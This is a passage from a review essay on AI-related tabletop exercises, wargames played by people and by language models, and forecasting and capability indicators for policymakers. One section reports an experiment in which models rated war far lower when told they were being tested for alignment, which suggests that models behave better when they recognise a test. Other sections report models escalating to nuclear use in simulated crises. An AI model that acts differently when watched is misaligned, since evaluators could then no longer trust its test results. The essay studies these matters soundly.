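In all of these scenarios, the government makes the decisions. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) instead examines what companies and civil society could do, drawing on interviews, published research and five tabletop exercises. It starts from the view that governments alone probably can't manage the risks in time, because private firms do most of the frontier work and move faster than regulators.

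Cibralic and colleagues recommend steps that they say organisations can take under existing law. Frontier developers and cloud companies could set up separate risk teams with a formal route for raising alarms. A small firm that only uses AI could begin by naming an executive responsible for it, listing its uses and making sure that a person can override consequential decisions. Large customers, investors and insurers could demand safety measures as a condition of doing business, and unions and employers could prepare for workers to change jobs. Insurers may be the most useful allies for the official with the power stations, since they can raise a grid operator's premium without waiting for a new regulation.

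### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

In most of the American exercises, participants governed the country where the leading AI developers are based. European governments have less influence over those companies, and some are trying to build up their own. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Each exercise used the "Day After" format and had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

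In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer. If ministers act against the company, they damage a strategic asset and admit that they failed to govern it properly. They also have no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depend on the developer's voluntary, possibly biased risk assessments.

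A government in this position can still make further funding conditional on better information, or stop buying from the company until it restricts access. The company can close criminals' accounts and check how they were using the model.

In the second turn, another developer takes these options away by releasing an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Criminals can download it and run it on their own computers, so there are no accounts to close or records to inspect. The government hasn't funded this developer, so it has nothing to withhold. Even if ministers persuaded FlowGPT's maker to shut out every criminal, the criminals could switch to the new model within hours. Early access to American models failed for the same reason in the UK's *Open Frontier* scenario.

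Governments can still protect the likely targets, but the officials found that their national agencies had never assessed how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. Without that assessment, the officials couldn't decide which systems to protect first. Their ideas included restricting access to the AI model and simulating attacks on important systems to find weak points. They also thought specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence.

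International cooperation caused more difficulty. Officials debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted countries or to share it widely, possibly even with adversaries. Wider sharing would help more potential victims repair their systems, but it would reveal what the government knew. The officials agreed that negotiations would be too slow if they began during a crisis, and they wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

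### Why the missing crisis threshold cost time

Cyberattacks happen every day, so a cabinet can't easily tell when they amount to a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues found that participants without clear triggers spent time debating what they were facing rather than responding to it.

Such debates are hard to cut short because declaring a crisis usually brings in senior ministers and emergency money, and may bring in emergency powers. In this scenario, it would also embarrass everyone who had supported FlowGPT. A minister who would rather wait can always ask for another report, which is a reasonable request while the evidence is unclear.

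Suppose, with invented numbers, that successful attacks double every two days. If the cabinet takes six days to agree that there is a crisis, it faces eight times as many attacks as when the discussion began. The cabinet could avoid most of that delay with a rule that ministers meet within 12 hours if AI-enabled attacks disable two power or water operators in the same week. The rule would require only a meeting and leave the response open, so a false alarm would do little harm.

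An agreed threshold saves time only if the government can measure whether it has been met. The rule would work only if somebody could quickly establish that the attackers had used AI, and the officials had no independent technical staff to do that. Counting attacks could also miss one very damaging attack, so the rule might need a second condition based on the number of people without power or water.

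### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* gives China and the AI company their own teams and plans, whereas nobody plays either in the RAND exercises. It grew out of a role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. They call *Intelligence Rising* a tabletop exercise, but its opposing teams make it a wargame in the usual sense.

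Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Because they can take only two policy actions per turn, governments have to neglect some problems. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and may keep their own choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results of everyone's actions together, often by rolling dice, and takes account of each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power.

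The teams try to build what the designers call *radically transformative AI*, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

Companies almost always race when research is public. They spend a good deal of time telling governments how important safety is, then neglect it themselves. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) also noted this pattern. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the choice of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever chose to wait.

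The race also leads to theft and sometimes to war. Stealing model parameters or research secrets was among the most common actions in all the games, and teams that believed they were ahead often learned near the end that a rival had copied their work. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system. Most of these conflicts were fought with cyber or conventional weapons, but a few were fought with nuclear weapons.

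In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take control of its chip factories. This slowed AI development without stopping it. (American politicians are rehearsing a related crisis. In July 2026, lawmakers took part in a wargame in which Chinese hackers used AI to disrupt US ports and railways during a confrontation over Taiwan, as ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game* (2026) reports.)

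Government teams were usually too slow, and were often still working on disinformation or data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale. Global stability, which the game scores out of ten, typically fell from 7 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. American elections made matters worse, because a new president would often drop the previous one's strategy.

Agreements to slow AI development or to develop AI jointly were rare, and at least one team usually broke them in secret. But the games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between states, and pausing development before reaching the most advanced systems also tended to help. The facilitators became more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

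Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their findings. The same three people designed the game, ran it and drew the lessons. They had written records from only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied mainly on memory. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. The players were mostly American and European. They tended to portray China as more consistent and responsible than the United States, which is better evidence of how they viewed the two countries than of what China is like.

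The game's rules produced some of its results. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead and create new problems unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments fell behind. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator sometimes asked each one privately whether it wanted to cheat, a prompt that real leaders don't receive. The game also gave the leading roles to large technology firms and treated start-ups as outside shocks, so it left out the rise of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as central players.

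The refusal to delay deployment is harder to dismiss, because many of these players knew about the dangers of AI and still went ahead. But the game may have encouraged them. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waited would have had no later turn in which to benefit. The test would be fairer if players didn't know when the game would end.

The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, so that players would take rapid change seriously and the political background would stay familiar. By 2024, this faster pace had turned out to be more accurate than the one they had expected.

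### Where the exercises agree and where participants split

The most consistent finding is the need for independent technical assessment. American participants wanted to check a company's claim to have built AGI and to trace an attack by AI agents, and European officials wanted to evaluate FlowGPT without relying on its developer. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* also concluded that governments need their own technical knowledge.

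| Exercise | Technical assessment | Thresholds | Links with developers | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two Moonshots* | Verify claims about AGI | Participants disagreed on what counts as AGI | A framework for working with AI companies | Race China or seek an entente |
| *Robot Insurgency* | Analyse AI agents and trace their origin | Wanted response plans and rules of engagement | Partnerships with AI companies and robot makers | Whether citizens should help destroy machines |
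| *Viral Uplift* | Monitor proliferation and detect outbreaks | Unsure when to escalate | Not among the main findings | Restrict models or focus on dangerous groups |
| FlowGPT | Evaluate models independently | Wanted agreed triggers for a national crisis | Regular information, with public money as leverage | Share intelligence narrowly or widely |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Build expertise inside government | Not among the main findings | Partnerships, and sometimes nationalisation | Whether to keep agreements |

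Participants also repeatedly wanted better links with developers, but for different reasons. In *Two Moonshots* the government needed a way to support a company, while in the FlowGPT exercise it needed information that the company might prefer not to share. A single liaison office could struggle to do both, because a company has less reason to be candid with officials who may act on what it tells them.

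Fewer exercises support the case for agreed thresholds. Only the European officials clearly asked for thresholds that would define a national crisis. The American groups ran into related problems, such as deciding when to escalate or what counts as AGI, but they more often asked for plans and capabilities. This may be because their scripts had already made it obvious that there was a crisis, for example by including 26 deaths in Los Angeles.

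Agreement among the RAND exercises is also weaker evidence than it looks. The American after-action reports share several authors and a standard list of headings, and analysts who look for missing capabilities after every session will find some. It is unclear whether these findings would hold with other designers and participants. *Intelligence Rising* provides some outside support for the findings on technical expertise, because a different team designed it with different rules.

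Participants could also ask for attribution tools, backup systems, secure communications and closer ties with industry without giving anything up. They disagreed when one choice ruled out another, such as whether to race China or negotiate, and whether to restrict models or leave scientists free to use them. Officials can't buy everything on the list, and the exercises give them little idea of what to buy first. RAND could find out by rerunning *Robot Insurgency* with a fixed budget and a price for each capability.

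## What an exercise can show, and games played by AI models

Suppose an after-action report on a blackout exercise states that ministers lost two days because nobody could say whether there was a crisis. A reader might conclude that such a delay can happen, that it would usually happen, that the lack of an agreed threshold caused it, or that the ministers have now learned how to avoid it. Each of these four claims needs different evidence.

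One run of an exercise can show that a problem is possible, provided that its events are realistic, but it cannot show how likely the problem is. In 1983 the US wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, and the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) credits it with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. A single game can reasonably have that effect, because one plausible counterexample is enough to weaken a general belief.

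The usual exercise has a few runs of one scenario, no comparison group and a discussion at the end. It can support the claim that a problem is possible and suggest causes worth testing. To estimate how often the problem would arise, organisers need many runs, in situations like those governments will face. To find its cause, they have to compare groups that differ in only one respect. To show that players learned something, they have to test them before and after the exercise, and preferably also test similar people who only read a briefing. Players often say afterwards that they learned a great deal, but they may have learned something false from a badly designed game.

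### How little a few runs can prove

Suppose every cabinet that plays an exercise orders a shutdown. If *q* is the chance that a cabinet would do something else, the chance that *n* independent runs all end in a shutdown is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *q* is the value at which that chance is one in 20, which is *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Six unanimous runs are therefore still compatible with about 39 per cent of cabinets choosing differently.

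| Independent runs, all ending the same way | Upper bound on the chance of a different ending | An exercise with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | *Robot Insurgency* |
| 6 | 39% | *Two Moonshots* |
| 10 | 26% | *Viral Uplift* |
| 43 | 7% | *Intelligence Rising* |
| 59 | 5% | |
| 299 | 1% | |

These bounds are too optimistic for most real exercises because the formula assumes independent runs, whereas real runs often share a scenario, a facilitator and a pool of players. Suppose half of all facilitators unknowingly steer every group towards a shutdown, and one facilitator runs all ten sessions. Ten shutdowns would then happen at least half the time, regardless of how cabinets would behave without that steering, so the result would not justify the 26 per cent bound. A misleading sentence in the script would similarly bias every group that reads it.

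Counting people instead of runs makes the mistake worse. The 119 participants in *Viral Uplift* had spent two hours persuading one another, so their opinions were not independent.

### Designers, players and sponsors

Designers decide what the crisis is, what the players know and what happens when they act, so an exercise's findings can reflect the designers' own beliefs. The slow governments in *Intelligence Rising* are an example. Running an exercise more times would not remove this bias, because every run shares it.

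Organisers also tend to get whichever players are available, who may be deputies or people already worried about AI. The stakes are low, since a player who orders a strike won't have to face the families of the dead, and players have usually come hoping that something will happen. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes this as a strong bias towards action that real crises lack. Low stakes might also make it easier to recommend unpopular measures, such as a tax or a blackout, because the country is fictional.

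The organisation that pays for an exercise may want a particular answer. Millennium Challenge 2002 is the best-known case, and people who took part still disagree about it. US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on the three-week exercise, which combined simulations with live troops to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the simulated enemy, a Persian Gulf state. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, and struck first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation he sank 16 American warships, including an aircraft carrier, but the organisers restored the ships and continued the exercise.

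According to Van Riper, the organisers then told him to switch on his air-defence radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and forbade him to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. He stepped down as commander partway through the exercise. He argued that the organisers had scripted an American victory and would cite it as proof that the new methods worked.

General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the restart, saying that without it the American force would have had nothing to do after the first day. Other defenders have argued that the simulation placed the fleet unrealistically close to the shore. But the command later conceded in its own report that the organisers had constrained the enemy so much that the ending was scripted.

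Pace and Van Riper can both be right. Restarting was sensible with thousands of troops waiting, and one sinking in a possibly flawed simulation could show only that this kind of attack needed investigating. The restrictions on Van Riper were acceptable if the aim was to rehearse a landing, but not if it was to test whether the landing would work. The command could have reported the exercise as a free game that the Americans lost, followed by a rehearsal that provided no evidence about who would win.

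### Control groups, varied scenarios and published data

An organiser who thinks that agreed thresholds save time could test this by assigning groups by lot, giving half of them a threshold and keeping everything else the same. A few runs may still not be enough to tell. For example, four of six groups without a threshold might waste a day, while only one of six groups with a threshold does. If thresholds made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 12 per cent of the time. RAND's plan to give some future groups a capability that earlier ones asked for comes closer to such a test, but it would be better if a lottery decided which groups got the capability, because the later groups may otherwise contain more experienced officials.

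Organisers can vary the scenario to test whether a result depends on one script. If thresholds help in a cyberattack, a pandemic and a dispute over chips, that dependence is less likely. Organisers can also vary the facilitator, and ask someone who disagrees with them to write one of the scenarios.

Published data lets outsiders look for errors. A useful release would include the full script, the rules for deciding what happens, the players' backgrounds and the result of each run. If an exercise contains secrets, organisers could usually still publish how many groups reached each finding.

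All of this takes money and officials' time. A ministry that struggles to get 12 senior people into a room once will not do it 59 times, so researchers have started to use AI models as players.

### Games between AI models

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, play military and foreign-policy decision-makers. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Those models are now long out of date.

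In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had committed.

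In 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of 21, there was tactical nuclear use. Models threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was the result of a model's action only three times, and in two of those cases a rule that imitates accidents had made the model's choice more extreme. (King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) attaches the 95 per cent to nuclear signalling, which includes mere threats and alerts. Payne gives the same percentage for games in which both sides signalled and for games with tactical use.)

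Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour substantially. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, but in 17 per cent of those without. However, the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

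The scoring also favours escalation. After each turn, the side that escalated further gains territory, with larger gains for larger differences in escalation, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins outright. Nuclear fighting destroys forces on both sides, but a model that answers a nuclear strike with restraint loses ground. It is hard to tell how much of the 95 per cent comes from the models rather than from this rule. Payne has published the code, so other researchers can change the rule and run the games again.

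League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let them set their own goals. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

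This suggests that goals drive escalation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot be sure. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. To separate the two explanations, they propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, split among the four combinations of goal or no goal and menu or no menu. With 100 runs of each combination, the margin of error on each escalation rate would be at most about 10 percentage points, small enough to detect a large effect.

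There are other possible causes. Payne suspects that training models on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a tendency toward restraint that pressure can overcome. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training data. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it.

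### When the wording changes the answer

A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

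Part of the gap with Payne's figure comes from counting answers instead of games. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, or about 30 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 45 per cent of games would include one. That is still less than half of Payne's figure, so the models, the rules or the style of question must account for the rest.

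Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often answered inconsistently. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. One run is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves. The choices also varied greatly with the acting country. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when acting for North Korea and 10 per cent when acting for the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Because answers to the same scenario resemble one another, Jensen and colleagues average within each scenario before comparing models, rather than treating all 380,000 answers as independent evidence.

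The language a model reasons in can also affect what it recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives models a fixed history of nine rounds in a board game and asks for one move. Under the rules, a nuclear launch is always the winning choice. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended it far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how a controlled experiment can isolate one cause. Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, in 32 scenarios that covered every combination of five factors. He began half the prompts with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." The average score fell from about 21 to 7 when the sentence was included, and it fell for every model. The chance of winning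 had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models when it was added. Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. But a model that recognises a wargame as a test may behave better in it than it would as an adviser in a real crisis, so a peaceful result is not much reassurance about the advice it would give.

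### AI adversaries against human players

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game in which 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives played the alliance against ChatGPT, which played Russia. In the scenario, which Wolfe (2026) describes in *Playing the Adversary*, Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. The game had five turns and covered about 24 hours. In their prompt, the organisers specified how much weight the model should give Russian institutions and goals, and penalised options that risked retaliation.

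When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that presented Norway as the aggressor. The NATO players then split between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument. The attachés and outside experts on Russia found this kind of pressure realistic.

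They also found the AI too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or acted out of wounded pride, and at one point it proposed an Arctic environmental conference that served no obvious Russian purpose. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the prompt's penalty for escalation and partly to the model's training. The result is almost the reverse of Payne's, and in both cases the models did roughly what the rules rewarded. Because the models and scenarios differed, this doesn't prove that the rules caused the behavior, but it is a good reason to read the rules of an AI game before its results.

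On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, held a game in which members of Congress defended the United States against an AI agent playing China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the agent, which had learned from Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. In the game's scenario, set in the summer of 2027, China effectively quarantines Taiwan and prepares to attack the transport networks that American forces need.

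This was the same exercise as the congressional wargame that news outlets covered that month, so it counts only once as evidence about AI adversaries. The date and the two House committees match those in CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), the notice for the event. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) also describes a specially trained AI agent and quotes Representative Michael McCaul crediting CSIS with building it.

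Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were physical, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved data or AI, such as logistics software. A side won a target by putting at least three more tokens on it than its opponent. In the first move, the Americans spread their tokens widely while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. In the second move, Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT firms that serve shippers. In the third move, it attacked AI-enabled logistics software that the Americans had left undefended, including the data used to schedule cargo.

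CSIS concludes that an adaptive attacker will find whatever the defender neglects. The token rules make that likely, whoever plays China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 30 tokens and the attacker can see where the defender's are. If the defender puts three on each target, the attacker can put six on five of them and win them all. A simple computer program could do this without any knowledge of Chinese doctrine. The choice of targets is more interesting, because the delay at the ports and the corrupted cargo data are specific weaknesses the government can check for.

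The game provides little evidence that Red Kraken accurately mimics Beijing. CSIS judged its own agent after one game of three moves, whereas George Mason asked outside specialists. Jensen, who led the benchmark that found single runs unreliable, co-wrote the CSIS account, which calls the agent effective at mimicking Beijing. The account also recommends that Congress fund such games and work with think tanks like CSIS, which may be good advice but could also benefit CSIS.

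It is also unclear how much the lawmakers learned. McCaul said afterwards that Taiwan was badly prepared, and wondered whether the Pentagon was making full use of AI agents. But Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* reports that he had already warned, before reporters left the room, that China was only three to five months behind in AI. Without a record of what the members believed beforehand, nobody can tell which of their views the game changed.

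### Searching for surprises

The best argument for using AI players is that their games can be repeated often enough to reveal rare events. If something happens in 2 per cent of games, six runs have about an 11 per cent chance of producing it at least once, while 500 runs would almost certainly do so. League and Dawson expect AI players to complete hundreds of games in hours, whereas human players would need months to complete dozens. Researchers can also keep everything constant except one sentence, which they cannot do with people.

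*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, found that in both AI games and human tabletop exercises, nuclear use was most plausible when a threat was critical but did not endanger the state's existence. RUSI's AI games mostly ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, whereas every game in Payne's tournament had a winner. The match with human exercises gives some support to the AI games' findings, but the same analyst worked on both, and the models may have been trained on work by the same strategists the players had read.

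Panda and Reddie object that games played by AI models produce data about language models rather than people. They see wargames as a way to study human judgment, with much of the value coming from how players argue and what they say in the debrief. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that human players forget things and bring grudges that models don't have, such as a dislike of the facilitator. She doubts that models will ever replace human players in games that rely on open argument.

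Running a game more times does not answer this objection, because a thousand runs of one model precisely measure that model's tendencies, including those no human leader shares. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models were apparently reproducing the historical record, and more runs would have given the same result. Using several models helps, but less than it seems to if they were all trained on the same texts.

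League and Dawson reply that leaders will increasingly decide with AI advice, so models' behaviour is worth studying for its own sake. That is a good reason to test the particular system a ministry plans to use, with its own instructions and documents, but it doesn't show that a model is a good substitute for a Chinese general.

The objection holds for frequencies. If 30 per cent of AI games end in war, that is no reason to put the chance of war at 30 per cent. The objection matters much less for a list of possibilities, because people can check an idea without trusting whatever produced it. Panda and Reddie themselves want models to help write scenarios and suggest how an adversary might respond. The official with the power stations could run 500 AI games overnight and give the oddest attacks to her grid engineers. If one attack gets in through the company that reads the meters, the engineers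 can check whether that connection exists. If it does, she can include the attack in next month's exercise with human players.

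## Forecasts, indicators and triggers for changing policy

If the engineers confirm that an attacker could get in through the meter company, the official knows about a weakness but not how soon anyone will have an AI model that can exploit it. She can ask forecasters how likely that is to happen by a certain date. She can also choose something to measure and agree with her colleagues now on what result would make them act.

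### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A single event can't show whether she is calibrated. Small probabilities, which matter most in security, take a long record to check. An official would need roughly 250 settled forecasts of 3 per cent to tell with reasonable confidence whether such events happen 3 per cent of the time or 6 per cent.

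Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose hackers will hit 10 of a country's 100 power companies next year. A forecaster who gives every company a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which ones to protect. Another gives ten companies an 80 per cent chance and the other ninety about 2 per cent. If hackers hit eight of the ten and two of the ninety, she is calibrated too, and her forecasts help the ministry decide where to send its engineers. The *Brier score* captures the difference by averaging the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.09 and the second about 0.04.

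EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Security officials ask mostly about consequential events, so the good overall result is less reassuring for them.

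AI systems can now make such forecasts cheaply. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly gives the same questions to a team of professional forecasters and a team of bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal, and four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, losing to the professionals by 12 points.

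The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark, which compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, can be settled from databases and are nothing like the unfamiliar crises that decision-makers ask about. It adds that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or merely repackage prediction-market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair for anyone trying to forecast the first AI-enabled blackout. The official could sensibly have bots update forecasts on hundreds of small questions every week, such as whether an open-weight model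 will pass a certain hacking test by March, but she would still need people to think of possibilities like the meter company.

### What AI forecasts can support

Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting AGI, because it hasn't arrived. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review the methods for RAND and warn that a good record on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 old predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from forecasts that had already failed. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

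Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap is reasonable, since employers may be slow to adopt a machine that already works. But Sarma and colleagues note that a change of framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Officials who plan around a single year from such a survey may therefore be relying on a date that different wording would have changed.

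They have more confidence in trends in computing power and AI investment, and in the shift in surveys, markets and models alike towards earlier dates. They rate specific dates and forecasts of economic impact as weak. The stronger signals are less independent than they look, because investors read the forecasts and forecasters watch the investment, so both may move together for a bad reason. Sarma and colleagues make a related point about Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target that the industry organised to meet.

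Sarma and colleagues mainly advise using forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and a ministry can likewise ask what it would need if AGI came in three years. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to be conditional on decisions. A 3 per cent chance of a blackout by June doesn't help an official decide whether to give grid operators early access. If forecasters put the chance at 3 per cent without early access and 1 per cent with it, she can weigh the drawbacks of early access against a reduction of two percentage points in blackout risk.

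The review acknowledges that preparing for every severe possibility could justify almost any expense. As with the British scenarios, a costly measure therefore still needs at least a rough probability for the event it prepares for, and some way to notice when that probability has changed.

### Choosing indicators

A good indicator differs between scenarios. In the British set, open models trail closed ones slightly in *Open Frontier* and by a long way in *Transformation Economy*, so the size of the gap helps show which of the two is approaching. Record spending on data centres would be a much weaker indicator because it would fit several of the scenarios.

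| Indicator | What a rise could mean for the grid | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks that models complete | Attackers can automate longer operations | Success on easily checked tasks may not carry over to others |
| Score on a held-out test of grid software | Models can exploit flaws in the operators' own systems | The test loses its value if its contents leak |
| Incidents per operator | Somebody is already using the capability | The figure also rises when reporting improves |
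| Share of AI research done by AI | The other indicators may soon rise faster | Developers hold the data, and staff estimates are unreliable |

A held-out test is one whose questions developers never see. Public tests quickly become less reliable because their answers may end up in models' training data. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the best score rose from about 43 per cent in 2020 to 86 per cent in 2023, and Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57 per cent of the time. They recommend refreshing the questions monthly, generating some of them during the test, and strictly limiting who can see the rest. For the official, that might mean a private copy of the control system with a new set of planted flaws for each model.

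Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, but they come late and are counted only if someone reports them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares reporting deadlines. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. When such a rule takes effect, the number of reported incidents will rise even if nothing has become more dangerous. An official should wait for a stable baseline before acting on the count, or track only events that operators would have noticed anyway, such as loss of power.

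Because each measure has its own weakness, Sarma and colleagues prefer to watch several at once and update them often. They consider the last indicator in the table the most relevant to sudden jumps in capability, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to observe.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public attempt to measure it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team did not use the unreleased models itself.

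METR's main calculation compares how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica adds that including other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also relatively slow, which makes the later increase look larger.

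A steeper slope doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and judged that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. A rule that applies when AI doubles the pace could therefore have a different result from one that applies when the pace doubles for any reason.

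Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it could be consistent with the lower figure. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and didn't speed up the rest, such as waiting for a training run to finish, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

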